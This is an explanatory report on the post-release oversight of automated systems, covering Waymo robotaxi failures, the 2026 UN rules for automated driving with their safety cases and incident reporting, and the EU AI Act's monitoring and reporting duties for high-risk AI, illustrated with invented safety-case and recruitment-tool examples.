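The robotaxis have 93% fewer serious crashes than human drivers overall, but ten times the human rate on flooded roads. If they had never driven on a flooded road, the reduction would have been 95%, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

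Breaking the crashes down by condition is of limited help. Even if the robotaxis were as safe as people on flooded roads, there would be a 10% chance of at least one crash there (1 − e^−0.1), so a single crash is weak evidence that they are worse. Several more cars would have driven into floodwater before there were enough crashes to tell. The regulator can learn much sooner by counting dangerous behaviour, such as how often a car drives into water it has detected. The school-bus and closed-lane faults would not have appeared in crash statistics, because Waymo reported no collisions from either.

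The average still matters when a regulator decides how much to restrict a system, because a restriction that sends passengers back to human drivers could cause more injuries than it prevents. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and they do it often. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus.

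The number of extra crashes depends on how much driving the restriction stops. If a pause at school-bus times had removed a tenth of the fleet's two million weekly miles for the eight weeks before the fix was complete, it would have removed 1.6 million miles. At the table's rates for ordinary roads, human drivers covering those miles would have had 0.32 serious crashes and robotaxis 0.016, so the pause would have added about 0.3 serious crashes. Whether it would have been worthwhile depends on how likely a car that passes a stopped bus is to hit a child, and nobody has good figures for that. Pausing only on streets along bus routes would have added far fewer crashes.

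Another reason not to excuse a fleet for mistakes that people also make is that a fault in Waymo's software is in thousands of cars at once, and can reach a new city on the day the service opens there. A fine may change the habits of one driver who passes a stopped school bus, but one good software repair can correct the whole fleet, so the company has less excuse than a careless driver for repeating the mistake. NHTSA could ask Waymo to report, for each software version, how many stopped school buses, flooded roads and closed lanes its cars met and how often they responded wrongly, and to publish those figures beside the crash rate.

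## The 2026 UN rules for automated driving systems

In the Waymo cases, US officials examined the driving software only after it had failed on the road. Under new UN rules, a manufacturer must argue beforehand that its system is safe and then check that argument against what happens in use. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes common vehicle rules, adopted them on 24 June 2026. The UN News article *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the rules' supporters.

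### Two instruments with different legal force

The Forum adopted two instruments with largely the same technical requirements, because the countries involved belong to two different treaties.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Who decides that a vehicle complies | An approval authority, before sale | An authority or the manufacturer, depending on national law |
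| Effect in other countries | Countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals | None |
| Whom it binds | Countries that apply it, and manufacturers seeking approval under it | Governments, which should start adopting it or explain why they cannot |
| Position in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Established, but without effect on manufacturers until a country adopts it |

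Europe and Japan use type approval, under which a manufacturer cannot sell a vehicle until an authority has examined and approved the design. The United States uses self-certification, under which the manufacturer certifies its own vehicle. The United States belongs only to the 1998 Agreement, so Regulation 185 will not apply there. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that members of the 1998 Agreement may adopt all or part of a global regulation, and must give written reasons if they find they cannot adopt it.

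Regulation 185 cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to do so in about a month. The United Nations (2026) sent the regulation to member countries as a draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. A country can accept the regulation but decline to apply it at first.

Mutual recognition saves manufacturers from repeating an assessment in dozens of countries, but one authority's mistake can spread to the others. Switzerland asked in January 2026 whether the draft's paragraph on the competence of approval authorities also covered countries that merely accept an approval. The United Kingdom replied that it covered only the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. A country that accepts a foreign approval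 therefore depends on the skill of assessors it did not choose.

### What a manufacturer must show

The manufacturer first declares the operational design domain. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, lists what the description must cover: geographic limits, road types and their condition, speed limits, weather, lighting, and other road users. An assessor can do little with a domain that includes "moderate rain" unless the manufacturer gives a figure, such as 20 mm an hour, and the car can detect when the rain exceeds it.

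The manufacturer also needs a safety management system that covers risks from design to retirement, and auditors examine this system. As with ISO/IEC 42001, passing the audit does not show that the product works, so the UN rules also require a safety case for the product itself. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Evidence for the safety case comes from simulations, test tracks and public roads. Simulations can cover far more situations than a track, but their results are useful only if they resemble reality. If a real car on a wet track stops 8 metres short of an obstacle and the simulated car stops 14 metres short in the same test, the simulation is 6 metres too optimistic. A car that stops 4 metres short in the simulation could then hit the obstacle in reality. The rules require manufacturers to show that their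 simulations are credible, and a June 2026 proposal for the final text added a duty to document each simulation's scope and limits, as GlobalAutoRegs reports. Authorities may run their own tests to confirm the results, but they don't have to.

When the system can no longer drive safely, it must fall back to a "mitigated risk condition", usually a controlled stop. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's guide, some systems may first ask a person in the car to take over, and must check that the person is ready. If nobody responds, or the system has no such person to ask, the car must reach a safe state by itself.

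Stopping is not always safe. For example, a Waymo car blocked one of the last open lanes on a flooded street. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Canada proposed in September 2026 that manufacturers state whether a car may stop in its lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space. The United Kingdom has asked what a car should do if expected help from remote staff doesn't arrive.

Each vehicle must carry a recorder for safety-relevant data. In the version drafters proposed in May 2026, the recorder keeps images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. NHTSA asked Waymo for at least 30 seconds on either side of each school-bus incident. Seven seconds may be enough to reconstruct a collision but could miss the start of a long exchange with a remote worker.

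The manufacturer must monitor its vehicles after release and send the authority three kinds of report. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, describes them in its comments on the draft as prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on broader trends. In the early 2026 draft, an occurrence could be reportable if someone needed "medical attention" or a damaged vehicle needed a tow, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group whose members make most vehicles sold in the United States.

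The safety case also helps to define what counts as a failure. Guidance that the drafters revised in July 2026 covers vehicles that do not reach a safe state in the way their safety case describes. If a car stops in a tunnel, an authority can therefore compare that location with where the manufacturer's safety case says the car should stop.

### A safety case for driving in heavy rain

Safety cases under the UN rules consist of claims, arguments and evidence. The example below covers one claim about a driverless car on motorways (all figures are invented). A full safety case would contain hundreds of such claims.

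| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In rain of up to 20 mm an hour, at speeds of up to 90 km/h, the car can stop before hitting a stationary vehicle in its lane |
| Argument | The sensors detect a stationary vehicle from farther away than the car needs to stop |
| Evidence | 40,000 simulated encounters, 300 track runs under sprinklers without a collision, and 12,000 km on wet motorways with a safety driver; the shortest detection distance was 110 metres |
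| Assumption | Spray from other vehicles does not reduce the detection distance below 110 metres |

The distance the car needs is

*vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*,

where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before it brakes and *a* its deceleration. At 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 4 m/s², this gives 12.5 + 78.1, or about 91 metres. The car detects the obstacle at 110 metres, so it has 19 metres to spare.

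An assessor could question the evidence even before release. By the rule used earlier for school buses, 300 track runs without a collision show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1 in 100 such encounters would end in a collision. The manufacturer depends on its simulation for evidence about rarer failures, so the simulation has to include everything that matters. The track's sprinklers drop water from above and don't reproduce the cloud of spray that a lorry's wheels throw up at sensor height. If the manufacturer adjusted the simulation to match the track, it probably leaves out the spray too.

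After four months in service, the cars' logs contain 14 cases in which a lorry changed lanes and a car detected the stationary vehicle beyond it late, through the spray. The shortest detection distance was 70 metres. None of the cars hit anything, because all were travelling well below 90 km/h. A car travelling at 90 km/h that detected the obstacle at 70 metres and braked at 4 m/s² would have hit it at about 46 km/h. Harder braking might have helped, but the manufacturer could not count on it on a wet road.

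The assumption is now false, so the claim no longer follows from the evidence. Sidley explains that manufacturers must have processes to investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use the findings to refine their hazard analysis. Here the manufacturer could immediately lower the top speed in heavy rain to 70 km/h. With 70 metres of warning, the fastest safe speed is about 78 km/h. The lower limit would leave a margin of 13 metres, although spray could be worse than in any of the 14 cases.

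Engineers must then add spray to the simulation, repeat the track tests behind a lorry, and rewrite the claim for whatever speed the new evidence supports. They should also search the safety case for other claims that rest on the same assumption. If spray hides a stationary car, it may also hide a person on the shoulder where the system would stop in an emergency.

The authority that granted the approval must decide whether the vehicles still meet the regulation. Before letting the manufacturer lift the lower speed limit, it should check that the limit has reached every car, assess the revised safety case, and perhaps run its own test behind a lorry. Under the 1958 Agreement, an authority that finds vehicles in breach of a regulation must ensure that the manufacturer corrects them, wherever the problem was found.

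However, the authority might not hear about the spray promptly. Nobody in the 14 cases needed medical attention and no car needed a tow, so neither of those triggers for reporting would apply. If no other trigger applied, the manufacturer might not report the problem until its next periodic report. A good safety case would prevent this delay by naming, for each important assumption, the measurement that would disprove it. The manufacturer could promise, for example, to tell the authority as soon as any car first detected a stationary vehicle at less than 110 metres in permitted rain.

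The drafters are now considering warning signs of this kind, which they call leading metrics. Research presented by the European Commission in October 2026 tested two of them on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.88, and the time left before a collision did so with an AUC of 0.83. Even with these results, most alarms would be false because crashes are so rare. Such a measure would therefore be better for comparing months or software versions than for judging single events.

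### Why the rules contain few pass marks

Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). European Union rules from 2022 had already called for manufacturer documents as well as tests because automated driving systems are so complex.

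A regulator can test brakes with a few stops from a fixed speed, but a driving system meets too many combinations of conditions to test them all. If ten features of a scene matter, such as rain, light and the speed of the car ahead, and each has five levels, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. At 20 track tests a day, testing each one once would take more than 1,300 years. If the regulator chose 50 scenarios and published them, manufacturers could tune their software to those 50, and the regulator would learn little from good results about how the system handles the rest.

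In a safety case, the manufacturer must explain why the situations it tested are a fair guide to those it didn't. The explanation can be wrong, as in the rain example, but somebody could check the assumption about spray because it was in writing. A certificate for passing 50 tests would not have included that assumption, and the data logged behind the lorries would have been consistent with the certificate.

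The drawback of a safety case is that the outcome depends on the assessor. Two authorities may disagree about the same case, whereas a braking distance should be the same whichever laboratory measures it. A tired assessor may also be persuaded that a long, well-written case covers everything. The results of fixed tests are harder to dispute, so the best arrangement is probably a safety case combined with some unannounced tests that the authority chooses.

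Newer driving software will make the arguments harder to write. In an end-to-end system, one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to steer. The rain argument relied on a separate detection step with a range that engineers could measure. An end-to-end model may have no such step, so the manufacturer might be able to show only that the car stopped in time. Japan told the drafting group in October 2026 that such systems also make it difficult to reproduce a failure or find its cause, and proposed working out whether they need their own requirements.

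### Objections from industry and consumer groups

NHTSA asked for comments on the draft global regulation in January 2026. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported its adoption but objected to much of the detail. Consumer Reports and AAMVA, the association of state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, mostly wanted the United States to go further.

The Alliance mainly complained that the draft was vague. A system must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver", but the draft does not define that driver's safety record. Manufacturers must also consider "reasonably foreseeable" situations without knowing how many are enough. Consumer Reports likewise asked how anyone would measure equivalence to a human driver.

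The choice of benchmark could easily decide the result of an assessment. Suppose drivers as a whole cause 10 injuries per 10 million kilometres, and sober, attentive drivers cause 5. A system that causes 7 is safer than the first group and more dangerous than the second. Under guidance drafted in July 2026, the careful driver is a general concept, and each manufacturer should explain how it applies the concept, taking national differences into account. The assessor can examine this explanation, but two manufacturers could still choose different benchmarks.

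The Alliance for Automotive Innovation would prefer to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk, which is already the standard in US vehicle safety law. US courts would be familiar with that standard, but it is no easier to measure. The group has a stronger objection to the requirement that a system "shall not cause collisions", since no driver can guarantee that. It is also right that NHTSA could not copy such wording into a US safety standard, which by law must be objective.

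Consumer Reports was more worried about who checks the manufacturer's evidence. It warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without meaningful independent assessment. AAMVA (2026) asked for third-party review, public summaries of safety cases, regular updates to them, and an international incident database.

Regulation 185 partly addresses this concern by having the approval authority assess the safety case. But the manufacturer still designs most of the tests, runs the simulations and collects the data. The Alliance noted that the draft did not specify whether the required independent reviewer must come from outside the company, how often audits must take place or what qualifications auditors need. It argued that a company's own staff can be independent enough if they work in a separate part of the organisation, and that outside reviewers could leak trade secrets.

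Internal reviewers know the system better and may well find more faults, but they have less reason to report one that would delay a release. An authority could reduce this problem by choosing a sample of claims and requesting the raw data behind them. In the rain example, it might ask for the recordings of 20 detections, check the distances, and notice that none of the recordings shows a lorry.

The Alliance also doubted that any country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft envisages. If the Alliance is right, the early approvals under Regulation 185 will be the least reliable, and they will be valid in every country that applies the regulation. For the United States, the group would rather have regulators inspect documents after release. This would take fewer experts, but the first real check would come after passengers had started riding in the cars.

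The Alliance warns that safety cases and incident analyses could become evidence against a manufacturer in US courts, and this warning has received too little attention. A company that fears lawsuits may write down fewer of its doubts, which would make its safety case less useful to an assessor. The Alliance wants legal protection for internal safety analyses. Complete protection would go too far, since it could hide a known danger from the people it injured, but a regulator could at least avoid treating an honestly stated assumption as an admission of fault.

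The last major objection was to the burden of reporting. The Alliance argued that "medical attention" could include getting a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a car may need a tow only because a minor knock broke a sensor. According to NHTSA, US manufacturers already report crashes under its standing order, within five days for the more serious ones and monthly for other crashes involving automated driving. The Alliance wants any US version of the UN rules to use the same triggers as that order.

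Matching the triggers would avoid duplicate paperwork for crashes, and NHTSA could accept one form for both purposes. But the standing order would not require a manufacturer to report the 14 late detections in the rain example, because none of them led to a crash. Consumer Reports wants more context in each report, including whether the car had left its operational design domain, whether the system had failed and whether remote staff were involved. It also asks for the number of miles driven. Most of this information is already in the manufacturer's logs, so the extra work should be modest.

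### The interpretation document and national adoption

Much of the remaining detail will come from a guidance and interpretation document, which adds no new obligations. The May 2026 draft included reporting templates and threshold definitions for critical occurrences, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Drafters reviewed nearly 60 requested changes at a July meeting, and a version dated 13 November went to the World Forum's session later that month, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The drafters aim for adoption in March 2027, so Regulation 185 could be in force for several weeks before the guidance is final.

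The regulation also needs correcting. In September 2026 the United Kingdom identified requirements that no assessment provision covers, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Manufacturers could therefore have duties that assessors have no instructions to check. Countries began meeting in October to compare how they apply the rules. A second drafting group starts its first session in The Hague on 7 December and has until January 2029 to propose amendments. Its topics include remote assistance, safe stopping, leading metrics and end-to-end AI.

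China has moved fastest at the national level. According to GlobalAutoRegs, on 30 July 2026 it published a mandatory standard for automated driving that will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. In January, its representative told the drafters of the global rules that China's rules would build on their draft and add more detailed provisions. If those provisions include fixed tests, other countries will be able to see whether the tests find faults that a safety case misses.

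The United States has so far chosen voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on a list of possible chapters for the guidance, including safety cases, safety management, remote assistance and monitoring after release. It will accept comments until at least July 2027. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency has also withdrawn its plan for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for companies that make or operate automated vehicles. Guidance may lead careful companies to write better safety cases, but it would not require a robotaxi company to show one to NHTSA before its cars carry passengers.

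## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems after sale

The UN rules cover a single kind of product, but the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies one set of articles to exam-marking software, credit scoring, medical devices and many other products. Providers must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and then monitor it for as long as people use it. In July 2026 a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, postponing most of these duties and relaxing some.

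### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Annex III lists uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. X-ray software usually falls under Annex I, and a bank's model for scoring individual borrowers under Annex III. Driverless cars are subject to EU vehicle law instead, and very little of the AI Act applies to them directly.

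The amended Act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes exceptions to the high-risk label. A provider can avoid the label for an Annex III system by documenting that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. But the system is always high-risk if it profiles people, as most software that scores job applicants does. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only convenience or quality control, unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), although the Act had set a deadline of 2 February.

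| | Listed uses (Annex III) | Regulated products (Annex I) |
|---|---|---|
| Original start of the main duties | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Start after the Omnibus | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The start date of Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, is less clear. *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital rules, treats them as binding on providers of regulated products since 2 August 2026. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date, but the site's *Article 15* page gives the later dates for accuracy and robustness. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set the requirements that providers are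 supposed to monitor. Until those sections apply, providers have no requirements to monitor their systems against, so authorities can probably make little use of Articles 72 and 73.

### A recruitment tool goes on sale

Suppose that in February 2028 a software firm starts selling a tool that scores job applications (the firm, its customers and all figures are invented). A supermarket chain that receives 1,000 applications a month uses it to decide whom to interview. An experienced recruiter would consider 200 of the applicants qualified, and the tool shortlists 170 of those, or 85%.

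Article 9 requires the firm to set up a risk management system before the sale. The firm must identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and test the tool against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". It must then reduce the risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". In practice the firm makes this judgement, much as organisations set their own risk tolerance under the NIST framework. In this case, the firm decides that the tool must shortlist at least 80% of qualified applicants. The firm must also revise its risk assessment as monitoring data arrive, so Article 9 continues to apply after the sale.

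The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. It gives no number for accuracy or robustness, but the provider must declare in the instructions the accuracy level and the measure it used, so the firm declares 85%. This declaration is probably the most useful sentence in the file for a regulator, because the regulator can check later results against it.

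Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in Article 15 and try to close the gap between its terms and those of machine-learning research. For example, the article requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently", but lawyers could disagree about whether a fall in performance from 85% to 81% is inconsistent or ordinary variation.

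*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness has to be specified separately for each use. For the recruitment tool, it might be enough for the firm to state that the tool will still shortlist 80% of qualified applicants when qualifications or CV formats change, but the Act does not require the firm to state this.

The firm then assesses its own compliance. No outside body has to examine recruitment tools, or systems for most other uses in Annex III, before they are sold. An authority may therefore not examine the tool until years after sale, if at all.

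### How the tool gets worse

In summer 2028 a new vocational certificate replaces an old one. The tool has never processed the new name. It still shortlists 85% of qualified applicants with the old certificate, but only 45% of those with the new one. Each year more applicants have the new certificate.

| Period | Qualified applicants with the new certificate | Qualified applicants shortlisted | Extra qualified applicants rejected |
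|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2028 | 5% | 83% | 24 |
| January–June 2029 | 15% | 79% | 72 |
| July–December 2029 | 25% | 75% | 120 |
| January–June 2030 | 35% | 71% | 168 |

Over two years, the chain rejects 384 people whom the tool would have shortlisted if they had held the old certificate. None of them knows this, and the chain doesn't either, because its recruiters meet only the applicants the tool has shortlisted.

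A robustness test before release could easily have missed the problem. In its non-binding guide to robustness, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, describes a test of software that detects false reports. The tester takes equal numbers of true and false reports, changes 5% of the words at random and checks whether the software still classifies them the same way. This is a sensible test of whether odd wording can change a decision, but the recruitment tool could pass it because random word changes are unlikely to produce the name of a certificate that does not exist yet.

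A fallback that sent every application with an unfamiliar qualification to a recruiter would have worked better. If the new certificate is as common among all applicants as among qualified ones, recruiters would review 50 applications a month at first and 350 by early 2030. At five minutes each, their work would grow from about 4 hours a month to 29. The firm could also have seen from the rising count that applicants were changing, without anyone having to judge who was qualified. According to a recital that AESIA quotes, technical solutions may include mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation outside "certain predetermined boundaries". But Article 15 provides only that robustness "may be achieved" through measures such as fail-safe plans, and this firm left the fallback out.

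Retraining can make the decline worse. Suppose the firm retrains the tool on applicants whom the chain interviewed. When 10% of qualified applicants have the new certificate, they make up only

(0.10 × 45%) ÷ (0.10 × 45% + 0.90 × 85%) = 5.6%

of the qualified people on the shortlist. The tool therefore learns from about half as many of them as it should, and may go on underrating them. Article 15 calls this a feedback loop, and requires providers of systems that "continue to learn" after sale to reduce the risk as far as possible. The chain could help by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants whom the tool rejected.

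AESIA interprets "continue to learn" to include programmed updates based on newly collected data. A firm that retrains its tool once a year might argue that the phrase doesn't cover it, but AESIA's reading seems better because the feedback loop is the same whether the tool learns nightly or yearly.

### What the employer and the firm must monitor

Under Article 26, the chain must use the tool according to the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it, and monitor how it operates. If the chain has reason to think the tool presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the firm and the authority. It must also keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months.

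Six months of logs is too little to show a slow decline. An investigator who arrived in July 2030 might find logs going back only to January, when the tool was already well below 85%. Those logs would cover 168 of the 384 extra rejections, and nobody could use them to identify the other applicants.

The firm has the wider monitoring duty. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72*, its monitoring system must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" performance data for as long as the tool is in use, so that the firm can evaluate whether the tool still complies. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so it should exist before the first sale. Financial institutions and makers of regulated products may build these elements into monitoring systems they already have under other EU laws, if the protection is equivalent.

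The sample formula from the chest X-ray section gives an estimate of the work needed to monitor the recruitment tool. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 77%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, someone must check 139 qualified applicants. One applicant in five is qualified, so a recruiter would have to read about 700 randomly chosen applications, which would take about 58 hours at five minutes each. A chain that read 50 a month would need 14 months, but if ten employers each read 70, the firm would have enough in one month.

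The firm might not get those readings. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider "where relevant". An employer could comply by reporting only the complaints it received, and rejected applicants have little reason to complain about a fault they cannot see. A careful firm would therefore require the monthly readings in its sales contracts.

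The Act does not specify how small a decline the plan must detect, or how soon. The original text required the Commission to adopt a binding act by February 2026, with a template and a list of what every plan must include. After the Omnibus, the Commission must only issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes the template as voluntary. It is due three months before the main duties start for recruitment tools, whereas the binding version was due six months before their original start date.

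Guidance is a reasonable choice for systems as different as recruitment tools and insulin pumps, but the template could still have every provider state the smallest decline its plan can reliably detect and how long detection would take.

### Would anyone have to report the decline?

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets out the reporting deadlines.

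| Type of incident | Latest report after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states) | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The rules are strict for a sudden, visible failure. The firm may send an incomplete report first, but it must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report.

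The recruitment tool's 384 rejections probably involve none of the four harms if people of all ages and backgrounds hold the new certificate equally often. The applicants missed interviews they deserved, but nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and unfairly rejecting someone for a supermarket job is not by itself a breach of fundamental rights law. The authority would therefore receive no report, however much the tool's performance declined.

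Suppose instead that young people hold most of the new certificates. In early 2030, 40% of qualified applicants are under 25, and 80% of these have the new certificate, compared with 5% of older applicants. The tool then shortlists 53% of the qualified young applicants and 83% of the older ones. EU law prohibits age discrimination in hiring, so a lawyer could argue that this gap breaches obligations that protect fundamental rights and is therefore a serious incident.

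Even then, the deadline runs only from the day the firm or the employer becomes aware of the incident. Someone has to compare age groups first, because the overall figure of 71% does not reveal the gap. A firm that never makes the comparison may never have anything to report. Makers of medical devices in the United States have a similar incentive not to look for problems.

The Commission's stated aim for incident reporting is broader than the wording of the rule. Its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which it opened for comment in September 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025), describes reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities spot "potentially harmful patterns". But a slow decline consists of events that are each too small to report. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* also criticises the Act for being vague about how serious an incident must be,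 so two firms could treat the same gap between age groups differently.

Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation comes closer. It requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in incidents that are not serious on their own, if the increase could alter the balance of benefit and risk. A similar rule for Annex III systems could require a report whenever performance falls more than a stated margin below the level in the instructions. The recruitment firm would then have had to report a fall to 75%, whichever applicants it affected. As in medicine, such a rule would work only if the firm also had to measure performance.

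### Correcting the tool

Suppose the firm discovers the problem in July 2030. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the employers that use it. This duty applies even if no serious incident has occurred. The firm had declared 85% accuracy and set its own minimum at 80%, which would make it harder to argue that 71% is still an "appropriate" level.

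The firm could start with a restriction, as Waymo did after the flood in San Antonio, and tell employers that day to read every application with the new certificate themselves. It could then retrain the tool and test it on applicants with both certificates. Some of the rejected applicants might still want the job, but Article 20 does not require anyone to contact them. The firm would have to tell the authority only if the tool presented a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the firm concluded that the decline was evenly spread, it could repair the tool, and the authority might never learn of the decline.

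The repaired tool needs a new conformity assessment if the repair is a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change made after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

| Change | Planned in the first assessment? | Effect on compliance or purpose | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm corrects a spelling mistake on the screen | No | None | No |
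| The firm adds new certificates every year, using a documented procedure and tests | Yes | Possible effect on accuracy | No |
| The firm replaces the scoring model with a different kind of model | No | Probable effect on accuracy and robustness | Probably |
| The chain alters the tool to choose staff for promotion | No | New purpose | Yes, and the chain takes on the provider's duties |
| Applicants change but the software does not | Does not apply | Accuracy falls | No |

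The yearly update resembles a change under the FDA's predetermined change control plans. But FDA reviewers examine a plan before they authorise it, while the recruitment firm assesses its own plan, so it could write a loose procedure and follow it exactly.

The definition does not settle how to treat an unplanned repair. Retraining that brings the tool from 71% back to 85% affects compliance by improving it. Requiring a new assessment for every such repair would give firms a reason to postpone repairs, but exempting them all could let a firm skip the full assessment for a repair that helps holders of the new certificate and harms someone else. A sensible compromise would exempt a repair only if the firm repeats its original tests and no important group does worse. The Commission has said it is preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

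The last row of the table matters most for drift. As with the FDA's plans, a decline in performance caused by new applicants does not count as a change to the system, so only the monitoring duty covers it.

### What the authorities can do

Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, which have strong powers to investigate. Under Article 74, they can obtain the firm's documentation and the data it used to train and test the tool. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have not been enough. EU market surveillance law also lets them make unannounced inspections and obtain products under a cover identity.

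The authority could easily test the recruitment tool by submitting 100 pairs of applications from qualified people, identical except that one names the old certificate and the other the new one. The tool would shortlist about 85 of the applications with the old certificate and 45 of those with the new one, a gap far too large to be chance. The authority doesn't need the source code, but it has to think of varying the certificate. It would get that idea from monitoring records that broke down rejections by qualification.

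If an authority has good reason to suspect a risk, it must evaluate the system. If it finds a breach, Article 79 requires it to order the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the firm does not comply, the authority can itself ban or restrict the system. Under the Act, a withdrawal stops further supply of a system, while a recall returns it to the provider, takes it out of service or disables it. If the authority ordered only a withdrawal, the chain could keep rejecting applicants with the copy it already had.

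Article 82 partly makes up for the lack of a numerical standard by letting an authority require measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An authority could therefore act on the gap between age groups without first proving that 71% accuracy is not "appropriate".

### The missing standards

The EU expects technical standards to supply much of the missing detail. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks whether a standard reflects the law before citing it.

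| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published, and cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft from May 2026, sent out for comment |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Separate project since August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Separate project since August 2026 |

The quality-management standard is the only one with legal effect so far. The Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) on the engineering news site Ingenieros.es. The standard covers the provider's organisation, so it has the same limitation as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The recruitment firm could comply with it fully while its tool overlooked three in ten qualified applicants.

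CEN and CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) tells providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It includes a chapter on collecting and reviewing information after sale and deciding how to respond. That should produce better records, but the firm would still have chosen the 80% threshold itself.

Standards for accuracy and robustness are furthest behind. In December 2025, AESIA still expected one standard to cover both. DIN, the German standards body, says in its listing *AI trustworthiness framework* that a separate project on accuracy began on 4 August 2026, and it gives the same date for robustness. The drafters can presumably reuse earlier work, but they have only 16 months before the duties begin for Annex III systems. *Lost in Vagueness* warns that the planned standards are too general to help a provider choose tests for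 a particular use, and proposes adding more specific layers beneath them.

Official work on measuring performance is also unfinished. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but sets no deadline. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists several relevant standards still in development in July. They cover the evaluation of computer vision and language systems, and performance measurement for classification and recommendation tasks. With such a standard, two recruitment firms could calculate "85%" in the same way, and an authority could compare their figures even without a pass mark.

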